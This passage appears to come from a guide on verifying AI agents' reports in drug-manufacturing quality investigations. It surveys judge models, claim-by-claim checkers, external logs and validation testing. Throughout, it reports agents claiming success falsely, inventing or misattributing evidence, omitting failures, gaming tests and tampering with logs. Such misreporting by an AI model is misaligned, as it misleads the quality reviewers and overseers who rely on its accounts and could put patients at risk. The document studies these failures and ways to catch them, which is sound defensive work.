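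A separate reader might have caught many of these failures. Wang and colleagues list independent judges that read the unused evidence as one of the controls that would address most of them, but they inferred this from the records and did not run such judges. Because every run in the sample had failed, the study also cannot show how often a judge would wrongly flag good work. In the remaining 28 per cent of runs, the record contained no evidence against the error, so a reader with only the log would have had little to find.

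The study itself depends on a model reading logs. A separate instance of Anthropic's Claude annotated each run, following a written protocol. In 88 of the runs, the researchers could compare Claude's findings with human labels for the decisive mistake. In 37 of those, Claude placed the origin of the error earlier than the human label did. The two labels have different definitions, so these 37 cases are not necessarily errors by Claude.

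A simple text search in the study, with no model involved, showed that a content filter had stopped the lead agent in 26 of one system's 58 failed runs. In each case, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Anyone who read only the answer would have taken it for the agents' work.

### When the answer is not in the text

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested whether using a more capable model is enough to fix a checker that makes mistakes. Their agent edited the sign-up pages of a web application to get more visitors to sign up. After each edit, a program that the agent could not access simulated a fixed group of visitors and counted the sign-ups. The count depended on features of the pages, including their size, the length of the text and the number of steps.

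The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an edit. The first accepted the agent's own verdict. The second used a stronger model as a judge, which read the agent's summary, the complete files, the changes and the judge's own earlier verdicts. The third kept an edit only if the simulated sign-ups rose. The researchers ran each method three times, with six edits per run, for a total of 54 edits across the three methods.

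The agent claimed that all 54 edits were improvements, but 56 per cent were not. Every edit was accepted where acceptance depended on the agent's own verdict. Sign-ups rose from an average of 33.3 to a peak of 95.0, then fell to 76.7 as the agent added features that seemed plausible but put visitors off.

The judge was stricter. Its instructions were to demand evidence and reject by default, and they included a warning that decorative additions could slow the pages down. Still, 44 per cent of the edits it accepted reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 37.5 per cent of the real improvements. For example, it approved a new banner with a list of benefits because the design looked clean and easy to use, and sign-ups fell by 23. The reasoning was sensible, but nothing in the files showed how these simulated visitors would react.

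Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task in which success was visible in the files. The pages had to meet five requirements, including an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge made no errors when it received the full text, the changes and its past verdicts. In an earlier version of the test, the software had cut off part of the judge's input, and 17 per cent of the edits the judge accepted had achieved nothing. The agent's own verdict did not improve in the same way, and half of the edits the agent accepted in this task made no progress.

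In the yield investigation, this suggests that a capable model could check whether the draft has every required heading, or whether a yield it quotes matches the attached batch record. However good its reasoning, the model could not establish from the draft that the seal leaked, because that depends on the physical condition of the press.

The experiment was a pilot, and its percentages come from very few cases. The 44 per cent is four of nine accepted edits, and the 37.5 per cent is three of eight improvements. The experiment used one agent model and simulated visitors, and the three methods judged different sets of edits. The researchers had not frozen their plan beforehand, and they later changed their main measure. The draft plan counted only accepted edits that had exactly no effect, which would have given every method a score of zero. The revised measure sensibly also counts edits that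 did harm. The simulator-based method has a perfect score by definition, since it accepted only edits that scored as improvements in the simulator. Because of these limits, the contrast between the two tasks is more informative than any of the rates.

External evidence can also measure the wrong thing. In one edit, the agent removed the email confirmation step for visitors. The simulator counted more sign-ups, but the judge objected that the extra ones would be unverified. Similarly, a drug maker might see yields return to 98 per cent after a corrective action because operators had stopped discarding damaged tablets.

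### Mistakes that models share

Using a checking model from a different developer should make identical mistakes less likely, but there is little evidence on how much. In studies cited by Park and Choi, Zheng and colleagues found that language models used as judges tend to favour answers like their own, and Panickssery and colleagues found that this preference grows with a model's ability to recognise its own writing. A judge from the same family as the agent may therefore be too lenient, although preferring familiar text is different from making the same factual error.

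Advani tested whether judge models could detect cases in which agents declared success although the task had failed. No combination of the five models and five sets of instructions did so reliably. The judges may have tended to miss the same errors as the agents, or the text they read may not have contained the information they needed, as in the sign-up task.

Gabor and colleagues, however, found that a judge model was very good at spotting coding agents that had gamed their tests, and that adding a set of hidden tests helped little. Park and Choi argue that this fits their own results, because a programming trick is usually visible in the code.

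A firm needs to know how often its checking model will miss an error that its agent has made in its own records, and none of these findings provides that rate. The 80 per cent in the example above is an assumption. Using a different model as the checker would not help much in that example anyway, because both models would be reading the superseded file. Having the checker fetch the master record directly from the document system would be cheaper and probably more effective.

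### From the agent's statement to a physical retest

The PCAOB's general points about reliability suggest a way to rank evidence about an agent's work. The table uses it to rank the evidence in the yield investigation from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's statement | The report describes all six other yields as normal | Anything the agent left out or made up |
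| Execution log | The agent opened four records, and two requests failed | The model may have ignored what it received |
| Second model reading the log | The model flags the two failed requests | The files may be wrong, or both models may make the same mistake |
| State of the source system | The batch database contains yields for all six batches | The original entries may be false |
| Recalculation | 1.88 million tablets out of 2 million is 94 per cent | The tablet count may be wrong |
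| Physical retest | An engineer examines the seal | The part or sample may be the wrong one |

Agents have tampered with logs, so the firm must have its logs written outside the agent's reach. Park and Choi recommend logs to which a system can only add entries, because anyone who can overwrite a record can falsify it. They also tested the barrier around their simulator before each run by placing secret text behind it and confirming that a trusted computer could fetch the text but the agent could not. A firm could test its log server the same way, instead of relying on a diagram that shows the agent has no access.

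A second model that reads the log adds no facts to it. It ranks higher only because a log of several hundred tool calls is useless until it is read.

Looking at the source system is a bigger step toward independence, provided that the checker does it directly. An agent might attach a table of yields copied from the database, and the table would look like external evidence. Auditors face a similar problem when a company gives them electronic information that it received from someone else. They must find out how the company obtained and processed the information, and then test either whether the company changed it or whether its controls would prevent changes. The reviewer of the yield investigation can avoid most of that work by running the query again.

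Recalculation shows whether a figure follows from the data, and it is strongest when the checker starts from the original entries and uses a different method. It cannot correct a false entry, because that requires someone to examine the material or the machine. Lara, Tifft and colleagues' *Design Control*, a guide for inspectors at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that inspections in the early to mid-1990s found plants that did not match their own safety documents. A reviewer who only compared documents could have missed these mismatches.

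In the yield investigation, the missing 120,000 tablets should have contained 1.2 kilograms of the active ingredient. If the powder escaped through the seal and the dust extractor was empty when the batch started, the laboratory should find about that much in the dust. A much smaller amount would be evidence that the worn seal does not explain the whole loss, however persuasive the report was.

The order changes with the claim. The log can show whether the agent opened six batch records or four, but an examination of the seal cannot. When two sources disagree, the PCAOB requires auditors to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the matter and to consider what else it affects. If the log contradicts the agent's claim that it opened six records, the reviewer also has reason to doubt the rest of the report.

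### The certificate of analysis as a precedent

A firm cannot physically retest everything, and drug regulation has never required it to. The closest precedent for partly trusting someone else's account of their work is the supplier rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures*. A drug maker may rely on a supplier's certificate of analysis, which lists the supplier's test results for the lot, as long as the drug maker runs its own identity test and periodically validates the supplier's results.

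The rule requires the drug maker to do the identity test itself because an accurate certificate can still belong to a different drum. The supplier tested a sample at its own site, and only a test on arrival can show that the delivered drum contains the same substance.

Agents make comparable mix-ups. Guo and colleagues saw agents use the wrong files, and Yang and colleagues found misattributed test results. An equivalent of the identity test would therefore confirm that the evidence belongs to the thing the report describes. For the yield investigation, a person or a simple program would look up each cited record in the source system and check that it exists, has the right batch number, and is the approved version. This takes minutes and does not depend on the agent's account. Like a chemical identity test, it would not show whether the conclusion is right.

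A certificate also has to contain enough detail for someone to check it. The Code of Federal Regulations has a fuller version of the rule for dietary supplements, which requires the certificate to describe the test methods and give the limits and the actual results. An agent's report that six yields were "normal" would not meet that standard. The report would have to name the record behind each yield, state the limits and their source, and give the six figures. The agent in the example would have had to invent two of those figures to complete the report, and a reviewer could have found an invented figure with a single query.

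Establishing a supplier's reliability means repeating its tests and comparing the results. The equivalent for an agent is having people use the original records to investigate some of the same deviations, without seeing the agent's draft. A reviewer's approval of earlier drafts can't replace this check, because if the reviewer read only the drafts, the approvals show only that the agent writes convincing reports.

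Regulators require more or less checking depending on the risk and the supplier's record. For containers and closures, a visual identification can replace the specific identity test, and the FDA allows a manufacturer to do this identification entirely in the warehouse once the manufacturer has established the supplier's reliability. The number of containers to sample depends partly on the supplier's past quality. Appendix B similarly requires buyers to assess nuclear suppliers' quality control at intervals that reflect the importance, complexity and quantity of what they supply. A firm could reasonably check an agent less if it formats procedures than if it investigates deviations.

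The comparison is weakest on what counts as the same supplier. A chemical plant usually keeps its name and address when it changes its process, and its customers expect to be told. An agent can change when its developer updates the model, when someone edits its instructions, or when it gains access to another database. Any of these can affect how it misreports its work, so the firm needs to decide which changes make the agent a new supplier with no history. Otherwise the firm may be relying on earlier results from an agent it no longer uses.

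## Checking an agent's report claim by claim

No single piece of evidence can show whether a whole investigation report is accurate, so a checker has to compare each statement with a source that can confirm or refute it.

A quicker option is to have a language model read the log and score the agent's work as a whole. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined such scores for 180 agent runs on 36 computing tasks. Every task had some runs that succeeded and some that failed, yet 139 of the scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55. A score of 0.51 is of little use to a quality reviewer because it does not identify the wrong statement or the evidence against it.

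Their own system checks each claim separately and keeps the evidence for it. It ranked a successful run first in 30 of the 36 tasks, compared with 24 for a scoring method that used the same model. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any tied run had succeeded.

### Splitting the report and naming the evidence

The checker first lists every claim in the report that evidence could disprove, with one fact per claim. For example, "The balance was in calibration and the retest passed" becomes two claims. "The investigation was thorough" yields no claims until someone specifies what a thorough investigation had to include. In Sun and colleagues' system, a language model lists the claims before any check runs, so it cannot drop or soften one after seeing the evidence.

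The system also records which claims depend on others. A step in the agent's argument gets the weakest verdict among its own checks and the steps it relies on. The system judges the final result only by its own checks, because a bad argument can still lead to a correct answer.

Reviewers who are short of time should check claims of completion first. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents. In two parts of the test, all nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

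Before looking anything up, the checker writes down what would settle each claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists four things to specify: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In a made-up example from the paper, a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The checkable version covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. For each one, a signed-in person must have approved the recipient and the attachment beforehand. The relevant records are the agent's log, the log of the server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway's log.

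Sun and colleagues also specify the minimum kind of evidence each check needs. The log is enough to check what the agent did, but it can neither confirm nor refute a claim about the state of the world, which needs evidence from the world itself. A separate model draws up the requirements for the finished work from the original task, without seeing the agent's report. Otherwise an agent could replace the task with an easier one, such as passing the tests it was given.

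Vague wording can make a claim hard to check. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated checker, SAURON, with human judgements on 2,586 criteria for the work of a personal-assistant agent. Of the 65 disagreements, 62 were about how to read the criterion rather than what the evidence showed, and SAURON usually took the stricter reading. A firm should therefore decide in advance whether "reviewed" means that the agent opened a file or that every page reached the model.

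### Fetching the evidence and testing whether it fits

The checker then fetches the evidence without the agent. The checker can take a record number from the report but opens the record in the source system instead of accepting the agent's copy. Similarly, in SAURON, one model proposes a claim and the location of its evidence, and a separate component retrieves the content from that location. If the location yields nothing, SAURON rejects the claim. A program compares exact values. For claims that need interpretation, another model is given only the claim and the cited passage.

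Sanayei and colleagues tested this design on 637 pairs of agent runs, one with a planted fault and one without. SAURON detected 97 per cent of the faults and raised false alarms on 2 per cent of the clean runs. Two other checkers that received the full log detected 74 and 84 per cent. Where the agent's claims conflicted with the actual state of the system, these two flagged the clean runs more often than the faulty ones. A checker therefore needs to read the log and compare it with the source system. All the runs came from one agent on simulated personal tasks, so the 97 per cent detection rate may not hold for quality records.

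Evidence can be genuine but concern something other than what the agent claims. Yang and colleagues require evidence to match the claim's object, conditions and state. In one of their cases, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that a particular pull request already contained it, but the project had merged that pull request more than an hour before the agent created the fix. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in two test cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the model had run.

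The evidence also has to cover everything the agent claims. Another agent in the study by Yang and colleagues had to replace text boxes with a drop-down list throughout a page. It changed one form, the software built successfully, and the agent reported that all changes were in place, but the separate controls for adding and editing entries still had text boxes.

### Supported, contradicted or unresolved

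For each claim, the checker decides whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it, or leaves it unresolved. Zhao shows that claims about "all" or "none" are much harder to support than to contradict. One unapproved email contradicts the claim that a person approved every email, but to support that claim, the checker needs evidence that no email is missing from the records.

The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of its log. The log is the same in both, so any rule that supports the claim using only the log will sometimes be wrong. An independent mail gateway would distinguish the two histories by recording the third email.

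Signing the log does not solve this problem, because a signature protects only the entries that exist. Zhao cites an experiment in which an agent's own software kept the logs, and each entry contained a digital fingerprint of the previous one. The fingerprints flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Missing evidence should leave a claim unresolved. If the approval server lost its log for an hour, the lack of a logged approval in that hour does not prove that nobody gave one, although the lost log is itself a record-keeping failure. SAURON marks any criterion it cannot decide within its budget as unmet. That is defensible for scoring agents, but a quality file should keep contradicted and unresolved claims apart, because someone must correct a contradicted claim, while an unresolved one may need only a record from the archive.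 A check that crashed or could not run should not count as a pass.

### A constructed example: a failed assay

An assay measures how much active ingredient a medicine contains. In this constructed example, a firm's tablets must contain 90.0 to 110.0 per cent of the labelled amount, and the assay of one batch finds 88.6 per cent. This is an out-of-specification result, which the firm must investigate. An agent with read access to the production and laboratory systems writes the investigation report, and a reviewer checks six of its claims.

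| Claim | Source the reviewer opened | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 related batch records were reviewed | Execution log; batch list in the production system | The agent opened all 14, but only 40 of one record's 62 pages reached the model | Contradicted |
| The balance was in calibration | Weighing printout; calibration system | The balance named on the printout had a valid calibration on the test date | Supported |
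| No similar deviation occurred in 24 months | Deviation database | No match in the last 15 months; earlier records are in an archive that is offline | Unresolved |
| The retest gave 99.1 per cent | Raw data in the laboratory's instrument system | The raw data belong to the right sample and give 99.1 per cent | Supported |
| A dilution error caused the low result | Laboratory notebook; store of retained solutions | The notebook records no error, and the laboratory has discarded the solutions | Unresolved |
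| The CAPA, retraining the analyst, was effective | Training system; later assay results | The training took place, but the analyst has run no assays since | Unresolved |

The agent opened every file but left 22 pages unread, and the claim about the 14 records fails because of that one exception. Those pages may contain nothing important, and the reviewer can find out by reading them. Even if the log had shown all the pages, it would have supported only the narrower claim that the agent received them.

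The agent's claim that the balance was in calibration is true, but the agent cited the wrong certificate. It cited the current one, which the calibration service issued a week after the test. The reviewer had to find the previous certificate, which covered the test date. Judged by the log alone, the claim was unfaithful, because the agent never opened the certificate that supports it. The reviewer should record that the balance was in calibration and correct the citation.

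The agent reported its result on earlier deviations for the whole 24 months, but it searched only the database the firm switched to 15 months ago. Someone also has to define "similar" before the archive comes back online, for instance as any low assay result for the same product or method.

The retest result is easy to confirm, but confirming it does not show that the batch can be released. According to FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), if nobody identifies a laboratory or calculation error in the first test, there is no scientific basis for discarding its result in favour of a passing retest. The firm must consider both results when it decides whether to release the batch.

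### Why the root cause is hardest to settle

The firm's systems record weights, dates and test results, but not why a result was low. To support the claim of a dilution error, the evidence has to rule out other explanations. The analyst may not have extracted all of the drug from the tablets, or the instrument may have malfunctioned briefly. The sample may have been uneven, or the tablets may really contain too little of the drug. A retest at 99.1 per cent is compatible with several of these explanations.

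If the laboratory had kept the original solutions, an analyst could have learned more by remeasuring the original diluted solution and measuring a fresh dilution of the same stock solution. If the original still gave 88.6 per cent and the fresh dilution gave about 99, a brief instrument fault and incomplete extraction would both be unlikely, and the error would probably lie in the original dilution. FDA recommends examining retained solutions promptly for this reason. It allows a firm to invalidate a result only if someone observed and documented an event during the test that can reasonably explain the result.

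Yang and colleagues found an unsupported cause in 25 of their 339 challenged claims. An unsupported cause would have serious consequences here, because if the quality unit accepted dilution error as the cause, it would invalidate the 88.6 per cent result and leave it out of the evaluation of the batch.

An unexplained test result does not necessarily block a batch's release. FDA describes a batch with an initial result of 89.5 per cent and seven retests between 98.8 and 99.1 per cent. The laboratory found no error, production showed nothing unusual, and the other test results were consistent with the retests. After a thorough investigation, the quality unit might conclude that the first result did not reflect the batch's true quality. The quality unit would therefore still have a basis for its decision if the agent's report stated that the cause was unknown.

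The claim that retraining worked depends on the root cause, and there is no evidence for it yet. Even good results would prove little at first. If the analyst made a dilution error in one assay out of 200 before the training, the chance of 20 assays without an error would be about 90 per cent even if the training had no effect (0.995^20 ≈ 0.905). It would take nearly 600 assays without an error to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The firm would learn more from a new control, such as a second analyst who checks each dilution, because it could introduce a deliberate mistake and see whether the control catches it.

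### Automated checkers

FaithDetector, the checker by Yang and colleagues, automatically compares an agent's report with its log. It uses the language model GPT-6 Astra to identify the checkable claims in the report. Guided by the researchers' categories, the model compares each claim with the conversation and tool results that preceded it. FaithDetector then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and a reason.

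The researchers tested FaithDetector on 2,356 human-labelled claims from 409 reports. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 86.98 per cent of the unfaithful claims (its recall), against 59.71 per cent for the baseline. Its flags were correct 90.93 per cent of the time (its precision), against 78.75 per cent for the baseline. The more structured check helped considerably, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the categories.

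In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down. The code actually required the user to press a button to load more. FaithDetector caught this error, but the baseline missed it. FaithDetector also raised a false alarm on a claim that an installation had created a file. The installation had succeeded and normally creates that file, but the agent had not checked that it was there. Quality staff might prefer this stricter standard, since they often need evidence that a file exists.

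The test left out claims that the human labellers could not resolve, so the rates do not show how FaithDetector handles claims like the root cause in the assay example. FaithDetector also reads only the log, so it might have detected the 22 missing pages but could not have opened the earlier calibration certificate.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that helps a person trace an agent's claims to their evidence. The system copies the agent's messages, tool calls and results, then has a model arrange them in a graph. Links in the graph show which file an action used, what it produced, which test checked it and which claim it supports. A reviewer can start with a conclusion and follow the links back to the original records.

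In one case study, an agent added a function to a software library, and the tests passed. It then looked at how similar functions handle missing data, added a safeguard and ran another test. In its final message, the agent mentioned one passing test run, while the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. A reviewer could use the same kind of graph to check whether a calibration record covers the balance the analyst used.

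Kim and colleagues present two case studies but report no accuracy figures. The copied records are reliable, but a model infers the links, so these may be incomplete or wrong. A reviewer can therefore use the graph to find evidence, but a "supports" link does not replace reading the record. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes a related method that also marks evidence showing that a claim cannot be verified from the log, such as a test suite that the agent never managed to run.

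*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines the agent itself instead of its report. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called internal representations, as it processes text. The researchers recorded these numbers at each step of 3,210 runs by three small open-weight models. People labelled each run by whether its final report falsely implied success. The researchers then trained a simple statistical classifier, called a probe, to estimate the risk of such a report from the numbers at the first step, the last few steps and the final report.

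The probe gave a higher risk score to the misleading run in a random pair of one misleading and one faithful run 91 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The better of two language-model judges that read the logs did so about 84 per cent of the time, but both judges were old models. The probe also works while the agent is running. When the risk score was high, the software prompted the agent to review its evidence and correct its account. For Qwen3-8B under a prompt that pressed it to finish, this reduced the share of misleading runs from 80.9 to 19.7 per cent.

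MCAIR gives each run one risk score rather than a verdict on each claim, and it provides no evidence that a quality unit could file. It also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which firms generally lack when they use a proprietary model over the internet. A firm that runs its own model could use the score to choose which reports to check first.

### When false claims are rare

FaithDetector's precision depends on the share of claims that are unfaithful. Its published rates imply that this share was about one in five in the test. At a firm with a better agent or simpler tasks, it might be one in 50.

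Suppose a firm checks 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false. At its error rates in the test, FaithDetector would catch 86.98 per cent of the 20, or about 17, and miss about 3. It wrongly flagged 2.24 per cent of faithful claims in the test, so it would also flag about 22 of the 980 true ones. The table also shows this calculation for the baseline.

| In 1,000 claims, 20 of them false | FaithDetector | Baseline |
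|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 17 | 12 |
| False claims missed | 3 | 8 |
| True claims flagged | 22 | 41 |
| Share of flags that are right | 44% | 23% |

The general formula for the share of flags that are right is

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)),

where p is the share of claims that are false, r is the recall and f is the share of true claims that the checker wrongly flags. As p falls, the false alarms come to outnumber the real errors, even though the checker is no worse at its task.

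A flag should therefore send someone to the source record, not count as a finding against the agent. Checking 39 flagged claims to find 17 false ones is far less work than checking all 1,000. About 0.3 per cent of the roughly 960 unflagged claims would be false, compared with 2 per cent of the original 1,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the claims are about. Three wrong page counts may not matter, but one false statement about a root cause could lead the firm to release a bad batch.

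The calculation also assumes that the checker's error rates stay the same as the agent improves. They may not, because the false claims that remain could be the subtle ones that a checker is most likely to miss.

### Bad work and missing facts

Checking claims cannot reveal bad work that the agent reported truthfully. Suppose the agent had written only that a search of the deviation database for "assay failure" returned no results. The log would support this claim. But if the laboratory's staff file such events under "OOS", the search would miss them, and only a reviewer who knows how the staff label deviations would notice.

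Agents can also pass on errors they have not noticed. In a study that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers planted faults in the results that tools returned to agents. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91 per cent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59 per cent. If an agent copies a wrong value accurately into its report, the report matches what the tool returned, so the reviewer needs an independent source for the value. Someone competent also has to judge whether the agent chose a suitable method.

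A list of claims taken from the report also cannot include relevant facts that the report omits. A separate list of requirements helps reviewers find missing topics. FDA expects the written record of a full investigation to cover the reason for the investigation, the manufacturing steps that may have caused the problem, the results of the document review, any earlier occurrences and the corrective actions. A reviewer who checks the report against this list, and against the rule on other batches in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Production record review* (2019), would notice a missing topic.

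Such a list would not reveal a missing result. If the laboratory had run two retests, which gave 99.1 and 89.7 per cent, and the agent had reported only the first, its claim would still be true. To find the other result, the reviewer has to work in the opposite direction, listing every test of the sample in the instrument system and looking for each one in the report. Zhao recommends comparing records in both directions for this reason. The second retest matters because FDA inspectors have found firms that repeated a test until it passed and then disregarded the failures, a practice known as "testing into compliance". But this comparison works only for recorded facts, so it would not reveal a spill that the analyst never wrote down.

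A firm that judges its agents only on how many false claims they make can make omissions more common, because the easiest way to avoid false claims is to claim very little. Yang and colleagues warn of this effect and suggest testing any scoring method on three versions of the same report: one that overstates the work, one that describes it accurately and one that hedges too much. In the assay example, an accurate report would state that the agent read 13 batch records in full and 40 of the 62 pages of the remaining one. A report that the agent "considered the production history" would give a checker nothing to contradict and would leave the quality unit unaware of the 22 unread pages.

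## Validating an agent before it is used

Checking an agent's claims catches errors in work it has already done. A firm needs evidence that the agent can do the job, and an estimate of how often it will fail, before giving it a first real deviation. Drug regulators require this kind of evidence for computer systems, and much of the method for producing it also suits agents. The method works less well where it depends on the same input always giving the same output, or on the firm controlling when the system changes.

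### Computer system validation

To validate a computer system, a firm lists the functions it relies on and assesses what would happen if each one failed. It tests each function in proportion to that risk, keeps the evidence, and approves the system before anyone uses it. *Annex 11*, a draft revision of the European rules on computerised systems, sets out these steps in detail. It comes from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which medicines inspectorates in many countries align their rules. Annex 11 was last updated in 2011, according to the Australian regulator, TGA (2025).

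Under the draft, the firm must approve its own requirements even if it buys the system or rents it as an online service. The supplier may provide a first version, but the firm has to check it against its own processes. The level of detail depends on the system's risk, complexity and novelty, so "investigates deviations" would be far too brief a requirement for an agent. The table gives some invented requirements for the agent in the yield investigation.

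| Requirement | If it fails | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every batch made on the same press since its last service | A bad batch escapes investigation | Past deviations with known batch lists | Agent's list, compared with the production system |
| Report every record it could not open | Readers assume someone checked the record | Lock two of six batch records | Execution log and agent's report |
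| Never change a batch record | The firm loses reliable data | Instruct the agent to correct a yield | Blocked request and unchanged record |
| Use the approved headings | An editor has to fix the draft | A few drafts | The drafts |

A test counts as validation evidence only if it traces back to a requirement. Before testing, the firm confirms that the system is installed and configured correctly. Testers then follow scripts detailed enough for someone else to repeat, and the completed scripts become the evidence. PIC/S directs more effort to functions that protect data and decisions, including access rights, calculations and error handling. It also emphasises negative testing, in which testers try things that the system should block or reject. A test in which the agent encounters locked records deserves particular attention, because agents often fail to report such obstacles.

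The firm normally finishes and reports the tests before it starts using the system. It may approve a system with open issues if it documents why they will not affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity. It may also use a supplier's test results if it checks whether they cover the version and process it uses. A developer's system card would contribute little because it covers the developer's own tasks rather than the firm's.

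### How FDA scales testing to risk

Testing every function equally wastes effort on minor features, such as headings, and leaves less for critical ones, such as locked records. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), guidance for medical device makers, offers a way to divide the testing effort. It covers software used to make devices or run the quality system, including AI tools, but not software that is part of a device. The guidance is not binding and does not apply to drug makers, although FDA's drug centre was consulted on it.

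A device maker first identifies what it will use the software for. Software used directly in production or the quality system, such as to automate an inspection or maintain a quality record, needs validation. So does software that only supports this work, such as a tool for testing other programs. The device maker then considers how a failure could affect the safety or quality of the device, and chooses tests and records to match. FDA calls this a "least-burdensome approach", in which the effort is no greater than the risk requires.

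Suppose a device maker uses one agent both to reformat training procedures and to propose whether parts that failed inspection can still go into a device. For the first task, an experienced employee might try the agent on a few documents without a script and record what happened. The second task needs prepared cases with known answers, including parts the firm must reject. Unscripted testing would still help there, because someone who knows the records can try incomplete descriptions and contradictory measurements that a script writer did not anticipate.

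The firm has to judge a document's risk by the decision it supports, not by its text alone. If a quality reviewer reads a summary instead of the original records, an omission can affect whether the firm releases a batch.

FDA also cautions that testing alone is often insufficient and that firms should prevent defects during software development. A firm that rents a language model does not take part in developing the model. It can control the instructions, tools and access rights, but it has to rely on testing for the rest.

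FDA has issued draft guidance on AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for one defined use. It does not propose validating the model, as Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*.

### Defining the job and the pass mark

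PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft from July 2025, supplements Annex 11 with rules for machine learning. The draft would keep large language models out of critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Firms could still apply its principles to less critical work. Although the draft does not use the word "agent", it is a useful protocol for testing agents.

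The protocol begins with the intended use. A specialist in the process must describe the task and the inputs, including rare variations, and approve the description before acceptance testing. Drapeau contrasts an agent that finds and summarises related deviations for a human investigator with one that determines the probable root cause. The second use requires much stronger evidence, even with the same model and records.

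A specialist can list the expected colours, defects and lighting conditions for a camera that inspects tablets. An agent's inputs are too varied to list, because they include anything an operator might type into a deviation form and anything the agent's tools might return. The agent also chooses which records to open, so it partly determines its own inputs. A firm can narrow the task by limiting the agent to certain databases and types of deviation, and having it hand over anything else to a person. In its comments on the draft, ISPE (2025) worried that "full sample space" could be read as a demand to test every possible input, and proposed a range of common, rare and borderline cases instead.

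The draft divides inputs into subgroups, for instance by site, equipment, or the type and severity of defect, because an average can hide a serious failure in one subgroup. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, Bhandari, a consultant, describes a client's AI tool that was trained on a sterile manufacturing site's records to classify deviations. At a packaging site, the records lacked words it had learned, such as "sterile", and it rated every deviation medium or low, including some that should have been high. Testing the tool on cases from the packaging site would probably have exposed this before the client used it there.

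The firm also sets the pass mark before the test. The draft's example measures include sensitivity, the share of real problems the model finds, and specificity, the share of sound items it passes. The pass mark can vary by subgroup, but it cannot be lower than what the existing process achieves. If human investigators find 90 per cent of the affected batches, an agent that finds 85 per cent fails.

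According to Drapeau, few firms could apply this rule today, because most have never measured the error rate of their human process. A firm could measure it by giving experienced investigators the same test cases as the agent, without the answers. This would also show how often experts disagree, which matters if the firm plans to treat one expert's conclusion as the right answer.

ISPE supports an "equivalent or higher" pass mark but notes that AI may change the process so much that a direct comparison is impossible. An investigator might read ten related records in the time available, while an agent might search 200, but the firm can still compare how many affected batches each finds. The firm also needs to compare the kinds of error each makes. An agent that makes fewer mistakes than people but sometimes invents a test result could do more harm overall, so invented evidence needs its own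 pass mark.

### Keeping the test cases away from the agent

PIC/S requires firms to test a model on data that played no part in its development, because a model can score well on data it has already seen and still do poorly on new data. If a firm splits one pool of data into training and test sets, it must do so before training starts. It must then restrict access to the test set, log each access, and keep no copies elsewhere. It must also record when and how many times it has used the set for testing.

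People who have had access to the test data should also not help to train the model. If a firm is too small for this, a person who may have seen the data can work on the model only alongside a colleague who has not. ISPE accepts the principle of independent test data but would delete much of the detail on how to achieve it, arguing that those instructions may be very difficult to apply.

A firm using a commercial language model did not choose the training data and normally cannot inspect it. Drapeau argues that the firm therefore cannot prove that the data excluded its test cases or near copies of them. A good score might reflect only memorized answers, so published case studies and warning letters would be poor test material.

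A firm's own unpublished deviations are safer test cases, especially those that happened after the supplier finished training the model. Collecting test data only after training is one of the draft's options. But if the model runs on the supplier's servers, the firm sends the supplier its test cases with every run. The contract should forbid the supplier from training on them, or the firm will need new cases each time.

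The firm does not usually train the model, but it writes the agent's instructions, and writing them can spoil a test in the same way. Suppose an engineer sees that the agent fails to search the archive in case 17, adds an instruction about archives, and does the same for every other failure until all the cases pass. The final score shows that the instructions fit those cases, but not that the agent will handle the next deviation. The staff rule should therefore cover the people who write the instructions and choose the tools. Once they have studied a failed case, it belongs with the development material, and the firm needs a new one for the next test.

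When past investigations are used as test cases, the database may also contain the final human report, and an agent that opens it can copy the conclusion. The firm therefore has to reconstruct the records as they stood when the deviation occurred. The human conclusion may also be wrong, in which case an agent that correctly disagreed with it would be marked wrong. PIC/S requires a process that ensures a very high degree of correctness in the reference answers, which may involve several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. For root causes, the best test cases are those in which physical evidence established the cause.

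### How many cases a clean pass needs

The draft requires enough test data for "adequate statistical confidence", overall and in each subgroup, but gives no number. A simple approach is to calculate how many cases an agent must pass with no failures.

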